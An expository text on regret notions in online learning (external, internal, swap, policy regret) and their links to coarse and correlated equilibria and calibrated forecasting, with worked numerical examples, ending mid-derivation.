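# External, internal, swap and policy regret as standards of hindsight optimality

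## Definitions of regret and of correlated equilibrium

Regret measures, in hindsight, how much better a decision maker would have done over a series of similar decisions if it had followed some alternative course of play. Hannan worked on the idea in 1957, and regret has since become the usual performance measure for algorithms that learn while they act. Game theorists care about regret because when every player in a repeated game keeps it low, their joint play comes close to an equilibrium. The type of equilibrium depends on the type of regret they keep low.

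Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, motivate regret with the example of someone who sells a decision algorithm and does not want the client to come back and show that a simple rule would have lost much less. Notions of regret differ in which alternative rules they allow. Suppose an investor looks back on a year of trades. External regret compares her results with those of holding one stock all year. Internal regret concerns complaints such as "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead." Swap regret allows a substitute for each stock she bought, with all the substitutions made at once. If her trades were big enough to move prices, she may want to know her policy regret, which compares her results with how she would have fared in the market as it would have responded to the other trades. The alternative course of play is called the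 comparator.

### The repeated decision

A learner has N actions and faces T rounds. In round t it picks a probability distribution pₜ, where pₜ(i) is the probability of action i. The environment sets a loss ℓₜ(i) between 0 and 1 for each action. The learner draws an action from pₜ, suffers that action's loss, and gets some feedback. Its expected loss for the round is Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i), which averages out luck in the draw.

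The environment may know pₜ, but it must set the losses without seeing the draw. Farina (2023), in *Learning in games*, notes that without this condition no randomising learner could guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. The environment could put a loss of 1 on the action drawn and 0 on the others. The learner would then lose T in total, while the action it played least often would have lost at most T/N.

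Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the loss of every action after each round, as an investor sees the day's prices even for stocks she does not own. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it played. Blum and Mansour give the example of a commuter, who learns how long today's route took but not how long the others would have taken. Regret is defined the same way in both cases, using the losses of all actions whether or not the learner sees them, so a learner with bandit feedback cannot in general calculate its own regret.

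The environment is called an adversary, even when it isn't hostile, because the guarantees have to hold in the worst case. How far the losses can depend on the learner's earlier actions matters more than hostility. To express this dependence, we write the loss in round t as a function fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) of all the learner's actions up to and including that round. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) lets the adversary fix all these functions before play starts. This doesn't weaken the adversary, since a function of the whole history already gives a loss for every sequence of actions the learner might take.

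An oblivious adversary is one whose fₜ depends on the current action xₜ alone. An m-memory-bounded adversary may also use the m actions before it, so an oblivious adversary has m = 0. An adaptive adversary, in the general case, may use the entire history. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, illustrate the steps with an investor who holds one stock at a time. If her stake is small, the market takes no notice of her and is oblivious. Add a fixed commission whenever she changes stocks, and today's loss depends on yesterday's holding as well:

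fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = ℓₜ(xₜ) + 1 if xₜ ≠ xₜ₋₁, and ℓₜ(xₜ) otherwise.

That is an adversary with a memory of one round. Losses that arrive m rounds late also fit the bounded-memory model, because the loss at time t then depends on the action at time t − m. If an investor's early purchases permanently shift the market, however, no fixed m bounds the adversary's memory.

### External, internal and swap regret

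The comparators must be limited in some way. Blum and Mansour show that if the learner is compared with the best sequence of actions in hindsight, which can change every round, then every learner has large regret on some sequence of losses. Suppose that in each round the action to which the learner gives the lowest probability has loss 0 and every other action has loss 1. The lowest probability is at most 1/N, so the learner's total loss is at least T(1 − 1/N), while the best sequence has loss 0. The regret is therefore at least T/2 even with only two actions.

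The usual way to narrow the field is to start from the learner's own play and alter it by a rule. Let φ be a function from actions to actions: wherever the learner played i, the comparator plays φ(i). Greenwald and Jafari, in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, built a general definition on this, with a set Φ of permitted functions as its only parameter. With the realised losses held fixed,

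Φ-regret = max over φ in Φ of Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) [ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(φ(i))].

A larger Φ gives the client more possible complaints, and so a stricter standard. External, internal and swap regret are three choices of Φ, and one table of numbers is enough to compute all of them. Define the saving

S(i, j) = Σₜ pₜ(i) [ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(j)],

which is what the learner would have saved by playing j wherever it played i, leaving the rest of its play alone. Then:

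| Regret | Functions in Φ | Number of functions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Constant functions: every action becomes j | N | max over j of Σᵢ S(i, j) |
| Internal | One action i becomes j, the rest stay | N(N − 1), plus the identity | max over i and j of S(i, j) |
| Swap | All functions F | Nᴺ | Σᵢ [max over j of S(i, j)] |

Swap regret is a sum of separate maxima because F can map each action to its best substitute independently of the others. With ten actions, there are ten constant functions, ninety single replacements and ten billion swaps.

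In *From External to Internal Regret*, Blum and Mansour include the identity function, which leaves every action unchanged, among the internal replacements. It is also one of the swaps, so neither internal nor swap regret can be negative. External regret can be negative, because a learner that changes its action at the right times may do better than every fixed action.

Two inequalities follow almost at once. Every constant function and every single replacement is also a swap, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so swap regret is at least as large as external regret and as internal regret. In the other direction, swap regret is a sum of N terms, each of them at most the largest saving S(i, j) in the whole table. Hence

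internal regret ≤ swap regret ≤ N × internal regret.

Swap regret can be exactly N times internal regret. Suppose the learner cycles through all N actions, and in each round the next action in the cycle has loss 0 while every other action, including the one played, has loss 1. Replacing one action with the next in the cycle reduces total loss by T/N, and no other single replacement reduces it, so internal regret is T/N. Replacing every action with the next one reduces total loss by T, so swap regret is T.

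With two actions, external and internal regret are nearly the same, because "always play 1" and "play 1 wherever you played 2" describe the same comparator. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria*, give an example with three actions where they differ. In each block of three rounds, action 3 has payoff 1 in the first round, action 2 in the second and action 1 in the third, and all other payoffs are 0. The learner plays 3, then 1, then 2. It earns one unit per block, the same as any fixed action, so its external regret is zero. Exchanging actions 1 and 2 would have earned one unit in every round. Over T rounds, the internal regret is therefore T/3 and the swap regret is 2T/3.

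Terminology varies across the literature, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls external regret "best-in-hindsight regret" and treats internal regret as another name for swap regret. Confusing internal and swap regret matters little when there are few actions, but a great deal when there are very many. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) explains why: a learner that picks uniformly at random among N actions in every round has average internal regret of at most 1/N whatever the losses are, because replacing any single action affects only 1/N of its play. If an action is a complete plan for a long game, N is enormous, so low internal regret is hardly informative.

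The term "no-regret" is slightly misleading. It means that total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average per round goes to zero even though the total may not be zero.

### An example with four actions

Suppose a learner has actions A, B, C and D. It plays A for fifty rounds and then B for fifty rounds, against these losses per round:

| Rounds | Learner plays | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
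| 1–50 | A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 51–100 | B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The learner loses 0.4 in every round, 40 in all. It would have lost 20 + 50 = 70 by always playing A, 50 + 20 = 70 with B, 10 + 45 = 55 with C, and 45 + 15 = 60 with D. The best fixed action is C, so external regret is 40 − 55 = −15, which means the learner did better than it would have with any fixed action.

Now the savings. Each row is the action the learner played and each column the proposed substitute:

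| S(i, j) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −30 | 10 | −25 |
| B | −30 | 0 | −25 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for C and D are zero because the learner never played them. Playing C instead of A would have reduced the loss by 0.2 in each of fifty rounds, or 10 in total. That is the largest entry, so internal regret is 10. Playing D instead of B would have reduced the loss by another 5. The best swap makes both changes, so swap regret is 15. External regret is the largest column sum in the same table. The column for C sums to 10 − 25 = −15.

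The column for C also shows why external and swap regret differ. A constant comparator that plays C gains 10 in the first half but loses 25 in the second. A swap can use C in the first half and D in the second, which keeps the gain and avoids the loss. If both halves grew in proportion, with T/2 rounds each, external regret would be −0.15T and swap regret 0.15T. As T increased, the learner would outperform every fixed action by a growing margin while falling further behind a simple correction of its own play.

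### Policy regret

So far the losses have stayed as they were while the comparator changed. Policy regret drops that assumption, since an environment that reacts would have set different losses for a different player. With X₁, …, Xₜ as the learner's actual actions, which may be random, Arora and colleagues' definition for constant comparators is

policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

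The second term is the loss of a player who chose y from the first round on. External regret replaces it with fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y), which keeps the learner's own history and changes only the current action. Against an oblivious adversary, past actions do not affect the loss, so the two definitions agree. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the policy definition throughout and trace it to work by Merhav and others in 2002.

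The four-action example shows how much policy regret and external regret can differ. If the losses would have changed after round 50 whatever the learner did, policy regret is −15, the same as external regret. But suppose the losses changed only because the learner had played A fifty times, and would otherwise have stayed at their first-half values. A player who always chose C would not have triggered the change and would have lost 0.2 in each of the hundred rounds, 20 in total, which is less than any other constant action would have lost. Policy regret is then 40 − 20 = 20, although the learner's actions and every loss in the table are the same as before. External, internal and swap regret can be computed from a complete record of the losses, but computing policy regret also requires knowing how the environment would have responded to other actions.

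Constant comparators are the simplest case. Arora and colleagues also allow sequences that change action a limited number of times, and they define a policy version of Φ-regret, in which the comparator incurs the loss fₜ(φ(X₁), …, φ(Xₜ)). Any comparator can therefore be used whether or not the environment gets to react.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a game, the environment consists of other players, each with its own actions and payoffs. A Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently. In 1974 Aumann relaxed this requirement by defining the correlated equilibrium. An umpire draws a list of actions, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everybody knows. The umpire privately recommends to each player its action from the list and reveals nothing else. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player, having heard its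 recommendation, does best to follow it as long as the others follow theirs.

Anagnostides and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0 whatever the other does, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, each gets −5. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which each driver stops with probability 5/6, so they crash one time in 36 and each has an expected payoff of 0. An umpire can do better by acting as a traffic light, telling the first driver to go and the second to stop with probability one half, and otherwise the reverse. Each driver can infer the other's instruction from their own. If the other obeys, a driver told to stop would crash by going, and a driver told to go would get 0 instead of 1 by stopping. Both therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of one half.

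The coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial proposed in 1978, is a weaker condition. Before hearing the umpire's recommendation, each player must either promise to follow it or commit to one fixed action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to a fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, but not the other way round. As Anagnostides and colleagues remark, the weaker definition makes most sense when players are bound by their promise, since a player free to listen first may well change its mind.

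A game with four actions per player shows that a distribution can be a coarse correlated equilibrium without being a correlated equilibrium. When both players choose action 1, or both choose action 2, each gets 2. A player who chooses action 3 against the other's action 1, or action 4 against the other's action 2, gets 3. All other payoffs are 0. An umpire flips a coin and recommends either action 1 to both players or action 2 to both. A player who follows the recommendations gets 2. A player who commits to action 3 before hearing the recommendation gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. No other commitment does better, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to play action 1 knows that the other will play action 1, and can get 3 by switching to action 3. Similarly, a player who is told to play action 2 can get 3 by switching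 to action 4. Since switching raises the player's payoff by 1 after either recommendation, the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

The ways a player can deviate from a recommendation correspond exactly to the deviations that define regret. Committing to one action before the recommendation corresponds to a constant function, and responding to each recommendation corresponds to a swap. If two players alternated between (1, 1) and (2, 2) for T rounds, each would have external regret of −0.5T and swap regret of T.

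### From swap regret to equilibrium

An approximate definition allows a small gain. Following Blum and Mansour, a distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player can lower its expected loss by more than ε through any function F from recommended actions to actions. Suppose now that the players have played T rounds and that each has average swap regret of at most ε. Let the umpire pick one of those rounds at random, each with probability 1/T, and recommend to each player what it did in that round. This is the distribution of empirical play. Take any player, and write xₜ for its action in round t, yₜ for the actions of the others, and L for its loss. For every F,

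expected gain from F = (1/T) Σₜ [L(xₜ, yₜ) − L(F(xₜ), yₜ)] ≤ swap regret / T ≤ ε.

The equality in this proof is what drawing a round at random means, and the first inequality is the definition of swap regret. If F ranges only over constant functions, the same argument shows that average external regret of at most ε gives an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. Greenwald and Jafari's framework extends this correspondence to other sets Φ, each with its own equilibrium. Hartline notes that, conversely, if the empirical play is an exact correlated equilibrium, no player has any swap regret.

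When the players randomise and one measures regret in expected losses, the umpire must also draw each player's action after picking a round, independently from the distribution that player used in that round. Any correlation between the players' actions therefore comes only from mixing different rounds.

Low internal regret also leads to correlated equilibrium, and Farina proves the result in that form. In this version, ε bounds the gain from replacing one recommended action with one other. The gain from a full swap could be up to N times larger, by the inequality between internal and swap regret. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* notes that both versions of the approximate definition are in common use. They coincide at ε = 0, so the choice between them affects how fast play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but not the set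 itself.

The record of play as a whole approaches equilibrium, though the players' behaviour may never settle from one round to the next. Hartline describes two players in a variant of rock-paper-scissors who take turns best-responding to each other. They cycle through the six pairs of actions that are not ties, and the record converges to a correlated equilibrium that gives each pair equal weight. This is an equilibrium of the single-round game, because the proof holds yₜ fixed when it replaces xₜ by F(xₜ). It therefore rules out that a player could have gained by changing actions against what the others did, but not that a player could have gained by changing what the others did next.

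## External regret and the best fixed action

Matching the best fixed action is a modest aim, but external regret is a strong standard because a simple algorithm meets it on every sequence of losses. The algorithm needs no model of the environment, and its regret grows very slowly with the number of actions.

### Why the learner has to randomise

An obvious rule is to play whichever action has the lowest total loss so far. Hartline calls this rule follow-the-leader and notes that it is optimal when each round's losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. On other sequences it can incur a loss in every round. Suppose there are two actions and ties go to action 1. Action 1 has loss 1 in odd rounds, action 2 has loss 1 in even rounds, and all other losses are 0. Before each odd round the totals are equal, so the learner plays action 1 and loses 1. Action 2 then has the lower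 total, so the learner plays it in the next round and loses 1 again. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000, while either fixed action would have lost 5,000.

Every deterministic rule has this problem. An adversary that knows the rule can work out the learner's next action, so it is in the same position as one that sees a randomising learner's draw. By giving that action a loss of 1 and the others 0 in each round, it can force a regret of at least T(1 − 1/N). With two actions, that is at least 1/2 per round, however long play lasts. The adversary can simulate the rule and write down the whole sequence of losses in advance, without watching play.

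Randomising among the current leaders helps, but Blum and Mansour show that the learner may still lose about 1 + ln N times as much as the best action. To do better, the learner must also give some probability to actions that are slightly behind.

### Exponential weights

The exponential weights algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, can achieve sublinear external regret. Each action starts with a weight of 1. If action i has loss ℓ in a round, the learner multiplies its weight by (1 − η)^ℓ, where the learning rate η is a small number. The learner then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Hannan found the first algorithms with sublinear external regret in 1957. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers, including Littlestone and Warmuth, made the regret bound's dependence on the number of actions logarithmic.

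Blum and Mansour's proof is short if every loss is 0 or 1. Let Fₜ be the fraction of the total weight that sits on actions with loss 1 in round t. Because the learner plays in proportion to the weights, Fₜ is also its expected loss. Those actions lose a fraction η of their weight, so the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηFₜ. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best action, which is (1 − η)^L* if that action's total loss is L*. Since the total starts at N,

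(1 − η)^L* ≤ N × (1 − ηF₁)(1 − ηF₂)…(1 − ηF_T).

Taking logarithms, and using two standard inequalities that hold for η up to 1/2, gives

learner's expected loss ≤ (1 + η)L* + (ln N)/η.

As L* is at most T, the regret is at most ηT + (ln N)/η. The first term comes from reacting to noise and the second from learning slowly. They are equal when η = √(ln N / T), which gives a total regret of at most 2√(T ln N), or 2√(ln N / T) per round. With N = 10 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.015 and the regret is at most about 0.03 per round. The same bound holds for losses between 0 and 1. A learner that doesn't know T can guess it and double the guess each time the number of rounds reaches it, which increases the bound by a constant factor.

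On the alternating sequence that defeated follow-the-leader, exponential weights tuned for 10,000 rounds has an expected loss of about 5,010.

Only the constant in this bound can be improved, because regret of order √T is unavoidable. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions has loss 1. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2, but one action will typically finish ahead by chance, by an amount of order √T. A sharper analysis of exponential weights gives √(T ln N / 2), or about 0.011 per round in the example, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) notes that this is asymptotically optimal as N and T both grow.

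Exactly optimal play is much harder to find. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, study a version in which play stops at a random time. The value of this game at the start is known explicitly only for up to five actions. They prove that, for large N, the optimal regret in this version is only about 11% below the earlier guarantee for exponential weights.

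### Large sets of experts and no model

Because the bound depends on ln N, squaring the number of actions only doubles the number of rounds needed for the same regret per round. The "actions" can therefore be experts, meaning any rules that recommend a choice in each round. Suppose an investor distinguishes 20 market conditions and holds one of 10 stocks at a time. There are 10²⁰ rules that assign a stock to each condition, but ln 10²⁰ is only about 46, so about 18,400 rounds are enough to reduce regret against the best rule to 0.1 per round.

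She also does not have to store 10²⁰ weights. A rule's total loss is the sum of its losses under the separate conditions, so running 20 copies of exponential weights, one per condition, produces exactly the same play with 200 weights. Not every large set splits up this way, but Blum and Mansour describe efficient methods for some other cases, such as choosing among all the routes through a road network.

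The experts can also start with unequal weights. If expert i starts with weight πᵢ and the starting weights sum to 1, the same proof works with ln(1/πᵢ) in place of ln N in the comparison with that expert. Simple rules can then start with larger weights than complicated ones. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) uses unequal starting weights to treat complex forecasting strategies as experts.

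No learner can guarantee low regret in fewer than log₂ N rounds. In each round, an adversary can give a loss of 0 to a random half of the experts that have lost nothing so far, and a loss of 1 to all the rest. The learner then loses at least half a unit per round on average, while some expert loses nothing. With bandit feedback, the regret bound also grows faster with the number of actions. The learner can estimate each action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action it played, and entering 0 for the others. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, and Hartline gives a bound of 2.63√(N ln N / T) per round for an algorithm of this kind. In the example with ten actions, that is about 0.13 instead of 0.03.

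The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. They need not follow a probability distribution or stay stable over time, and the learner need not have the true environment among its hypotheses. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, derives bounds for learners that don't know the range of the payoffs in advance. The guarantee also covers adaptive adversaries, although the fixed action is then judged by losses that the learner's own play influenced.

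### What low external regret achieves in games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. Each player has a mixed strategy that keeps its expected loss at or below a number v, the minimax value, whatever the opponent does. A learner with external regret R over T rounds has an average loss of at most v + R/T, even if it doesn't know the rules of the game. This is because some fixed action would have lost at most v per round on average against the opponent's actual mix of actions, and the learner did at most R/T per round worse than the best fixed action. If the opponent plays badly, the learner may do much better than v.

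*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out that this guarantee is unilateral because it assumes nothing about how the opponent plays. If both players have low external regret, their average strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium.

In other games, low external regret for every player leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. However, computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable even with two players. With exponential weights, play comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after on the order of (ln N)/ε² rounds. Play can converge faster when all the players use suitable algorithms, because each player's opponents then change their behaviour smoothly. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) obtains near-constant total regret in this setting, whereas regret of order √T is unavoidable against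 an adversary. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) and *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) also study this question.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is good enough for some purposes. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and each resource costs more the more players use it. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, recall a classic result for costs of the form ax + b, where x is the number of users and a and b are nonnegative. The total cost in any coarse correlated equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible. Blum and Mansour show that low external regret even brings traffic close to a Nash equilibrium when there are very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on congestion.

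### Mistakes that external regret misses

The main weakness of external regret is that it adds up results over the whole period, so good play with one action can hide bad play with another. In Hartline's variant of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. If play alternates between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, each player wins half the time and averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and the other two fixed actions would have done worse because of the ties, so neither player has any external regret. Yet whenever a player chose paper, the opponent chose scissors, and rock would have scored 1 instead of −1.

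A player with no external regret can even be playing strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium made up entirely of such actions. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each can also choose A⁻ or B⁻, which count as A and B for matching but reduce the player's own payoff by ε. A fair coin decides whether both play A⁻ or both play B⁻. With ε = 0.3, each gets 0.7 per round. Always playing A or always playing B would earn 0.5 on average, so neither player gains by switching to a fixed action. But playing A instead of A⁻, and B instead of B⁻, would earn 1 every round. The example works for any ε up to 1/2. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), a study of computer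 poker, gives another example, in which the equilibrium recommends a strictly dominated action 25% of the time.

Piliouras and colleagues construct learners that behave this way. Two drivers follow a script in which they alternate between two roads, never using the same one at once, and both pay an unnecessary toll on every trip. Each driver keeps to the script as long as the costs it observes match the ones it expects, and otherwise switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. Each therefore has vanishing external regret against any opponent, but when the two play each other, both choose a strictly dominated action in every round.

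These learners are contrived, and exponential weights does not behave this way. If action j does worse than action k by at least ε in every round, then after t rounds j's weight is at most (1 − η)^(εt) times k's. With η = 0.015 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is below 0.001 after 5,000 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a broad class of other no-regret algorithms also abandons strictly dominated actions in two-player games. So the example shows that low external regret does not guarantee sensible play, but it is a much weaker objection to the algorithms people normally use to achieve low regret.

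The rock-paper-scissors mistake is harder to dismiss, because paper is not dominated and is wrong only when the player chooses it. Piliouras and colleagues note that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time limit of exponential weights, achieves low external regret but not low swap regret. An opponent who plans ahead can profit from such mistakes.

### Adding experts

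A defender of external regret can reply that the list of experts was too short. In the alternating game, the list could contain all nine rules that pick one action for odd rounds and one for even rounds. One of these rules wins every round against the same sequence of opposing moves, so the player now has an external regret of 1 per round. The bound for exponential weights grows only by a factor of √2, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

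The same repair works for the four-action example, in which the learner had negative external regret but should have played C in the first half and D in the second. If we extend that example to 10,000 rounds and add every rule that switches once between two actions, there are about 120,000 experts, and exponential weights has regret of at most about 684 against the best of them. Its loss is therefore at most 2,500 + 684 = 3,184, compared with 4,000 for the original learner.

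This works only if the list contains a rule that follows the right pattern. In the game with A⁻ and B⁻, the coin flips follow no pattern. An expert that sees the coin would earn 1 per round and expose the mistake, but one that uses only the round number or past play averages at most 0.5, less than the learner's 0.7. The learner's own action, however, reveals how the coin fell, so the rule "play A wherever you played A⁻, and B wherever you played B⁻" corrects the mistake without access to the coin. No list of experts with fixed recommendations can include this rule, because its advice depends on what the learner was about to do.

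## Internal regret, calibrated forecasts and correlated equilibrium

The rule that corrects the mistake with A⁻ and B⁻ needs only the action the learner is about to take, which the learner always knows. This is the basic argument for internal regret as a standard. Suppose the rounds are grouped by the action the learner took. Perchet (2011), in *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring*, describes low internal regret as low external regret within every group, which means that on the rounds where the learner played i, no other single action would have done noticeably better. A learner that fails this test could have improved by replacing one action with another whenever it was about to play the first, without any new expert or better model of the world.

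In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) came to this standard from a puzzle in game theory. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to expect the others to play their part in it, but it is unclear why they should expect this, especially when a game has several equilibria. Foster and Vohra assumed only that each player's forecasts of the other are calibrated, which means roughly that they turn out right on average. They proved that play then approaches correlated equilibrium, and they produced such forecasts with a method that keeps internal regret low.

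### Calibrated forecasts

In each round a forecaster announces a forecast q, which gives a probability q(y) to every outcome y. Let n(q) be the number of rounds with forecast q, and let ρ(q, y) be the fraction of those rounds in which y happened. The calibration score after T rounds is

C = Σ_q [n(q)/T] Σ_y |ρ(q, y) − q(y)|.

The forecaster is calibrated if C goes to zero as T grows. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 days, of which 30 are rainy, and a 20% chance on another 50, of which 10 are rainy. The 20% forecasts match the observed frequency exactly. It rained on 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, so those forecasts are off by 0.1 for rain and 0.1 for dry weather. They cover half of the days, so C is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

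Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and the other says 50% every day. Both have a calibration score of 0, but the first has an average squared error of 0 and the second has one of 0.25.

People can safely act on calibrated forecasts. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a planner who earns $100 from an outdoor picnic if the day is dry, loses $900 if it rains, and gets nothing if she cancels. She should hold the picnic whenever the chance of rain is below 10%. Suppose she holds it on 600 days with a forecast of 2% and 400 days with a forecast of 8%. If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, it rains on 12 + 32 = 44 of those 1,000 days, and she earns an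 average of $56 per picnic. She would have been worse off cancelling on those days. The forecaster doesn't need to know her payoffs, and the same forecasts would work equally well for someone with a different threshold.

### From calibrated forecasts to correlated equilibrium

In Foster and Vohra's theorem, two players play a game repeatedly. Each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best reply to its forecast. If a forecast has several best replies, the player always chooses the same one. Under these conditions, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

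The proof starts with the forecasts to which a given action x is a best reply. Call this set M(x), and let u(x, y) be the player's payoff. A forecast q belongs to M(x) if

Σ_y q(y) [u(x, y) − u(x′, y)] ≥ 0 for every other action x′.

These conditions are linear in q, so if two forecasts satisfy them, any average of the two does too. M(x) is therefore convex. In the picnic example, the set for "hold the picnic" is the interval from 0 to 10%, which is convex.

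Now collect the rounds on which the player chose x, and let w(q) be the share of them that had forecast q. The opponent's action frequencies on those rounds are

Σ_q w(q) ρ(q, y) = Σ_q w(q) q(y) + Σ_q w(q) [ρ(q, y) − q(y)].

The player chose x as a best reply, so every forecast in the sum belongs to M(x). Since M(x) is convex, their average Σ_q w(q) q(y) belongs to it too. The remaining sum goes to zero because the forecasts are calibrated. This step requires that the share of rounds in which the player chooses x not go to zero, but if it does, x has no weight in the limit. Since M(x) is closed, the opponent's limiting frequencies on the rounds where the player chose x lie in M(x), and x is a best reply to them.

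Suppose, as before, that an umpire draws recommendations from the record of play. A player told to play x expects the opponent to act with the frequencies just calculated, and x is a best reply to them. The same holds for the other player, so the limit is a correlated equilibrium. No umpire took part in the game itself, and the players' actions became correlated because both based their forecasts on the same history.

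If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the argument also gives a bound for a finite number of rounds. On the rounds with forecast q, no substitute action would have gained anything if the opponent's frequencies had been exactly q. Replacing q with the true frequencies changes the gain by at most Σ_y |ρ(q, y) − q(y)|. Averaging over all forecasts bounds the player's swap regret per round by C. This half of the argument assumes nothing about how the opponent chooses its actions.

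### Ties and the converse

The condition on ties is necessary, as Foster and Vohra show with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose both forecast 50–50 in every round, so heads and tails are equally good, and both break the tie by playing tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Each sees heads half the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. The coins always match, so the column player loses every round but would have won every round by swapping heads and tails.

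The proof fails here because the same forecast leads to different actions. The 50–50 forecast is right over all rounds but wrong on the even rounds, which are exactly the rounds when the column player shows heads. If both players instead always played heads in a tie, a forecast of 50–50 in every round would no longer be calibrated.

Foster and Vohra also prove a converse: in almost every game, calibrated players can converge to any correlated equilibrium. The proof starts with a sequence of joint actions whose frequencies converge to the given equilibrium. Before each round, each player forecasts the opponent's action using its equilibrium distribution, conditional on the player being recommended their own next action in the sequence. These forecasts are calibrated by construction, and each player's next action is a best reply to their forecast by the definition of correlated equilibrium.

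The difficulty is that two recommendations may lead to the same forecast, while a fixed rule for ties allows only one reply to it. In almost every game, one can shift the forecast slightly so that the scheduled action becomes the only best reply, and then let the shift shrink to zero. This works whenever the set M(x) has an interior. Foster and Vohra give a game in which it doesn't (each cell shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's):

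| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays C | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the row player mixes A and B equally and the column player chooses 1, each gets 2 and neither can gain by deviating. But A and B are best replies only when the row player is certain that the column player will choose 1. With a fixed rule for ties, the row player therefore never uses both. The column player would switch to 2 if the row player used only A, and to 3 if it used only B. The only outcome that calibrated players can reach is C against 2, which gives each player 1.

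The theorem also provides a Bayesian argument for correlated equilibrium. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian assigns probability zero to the sequences on which their own forecasts are not calibrated. Players who share a prior therefore expect everyone to be calibrated, and so expect play to approach correlated equilibrium. But this expectation may be mistaken if the prior is wrong, so the theorem is more useful if players can be calibrated without relying on a prior.

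### Calibration without a model

Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. In an example from Dawid, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. An adversary who knows the forecaster's rule can write this sequence down in advance, and can defeat any deterministic learner in the same way. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* describes the problem as a game against Nature and shows that a forecaster who randomises can win it.

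Their forecaster chooses at random from k possible forecasts. The method works for any k actions with losses between 0 and 1, so it is easiest to describe it for a general learner first. Take the savings S(i, j) from the rounds played so far, where S(i, j) is what the learner would have saved by playing j wherever it played i. Let R(i, j) equal S(i, j) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. In the next round, the learner uses probabilities p(1), …, p(k) that satisfy

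p(i) Σⱼ R(i, j) = Σⱼ p(j) R(j, i) for every i.

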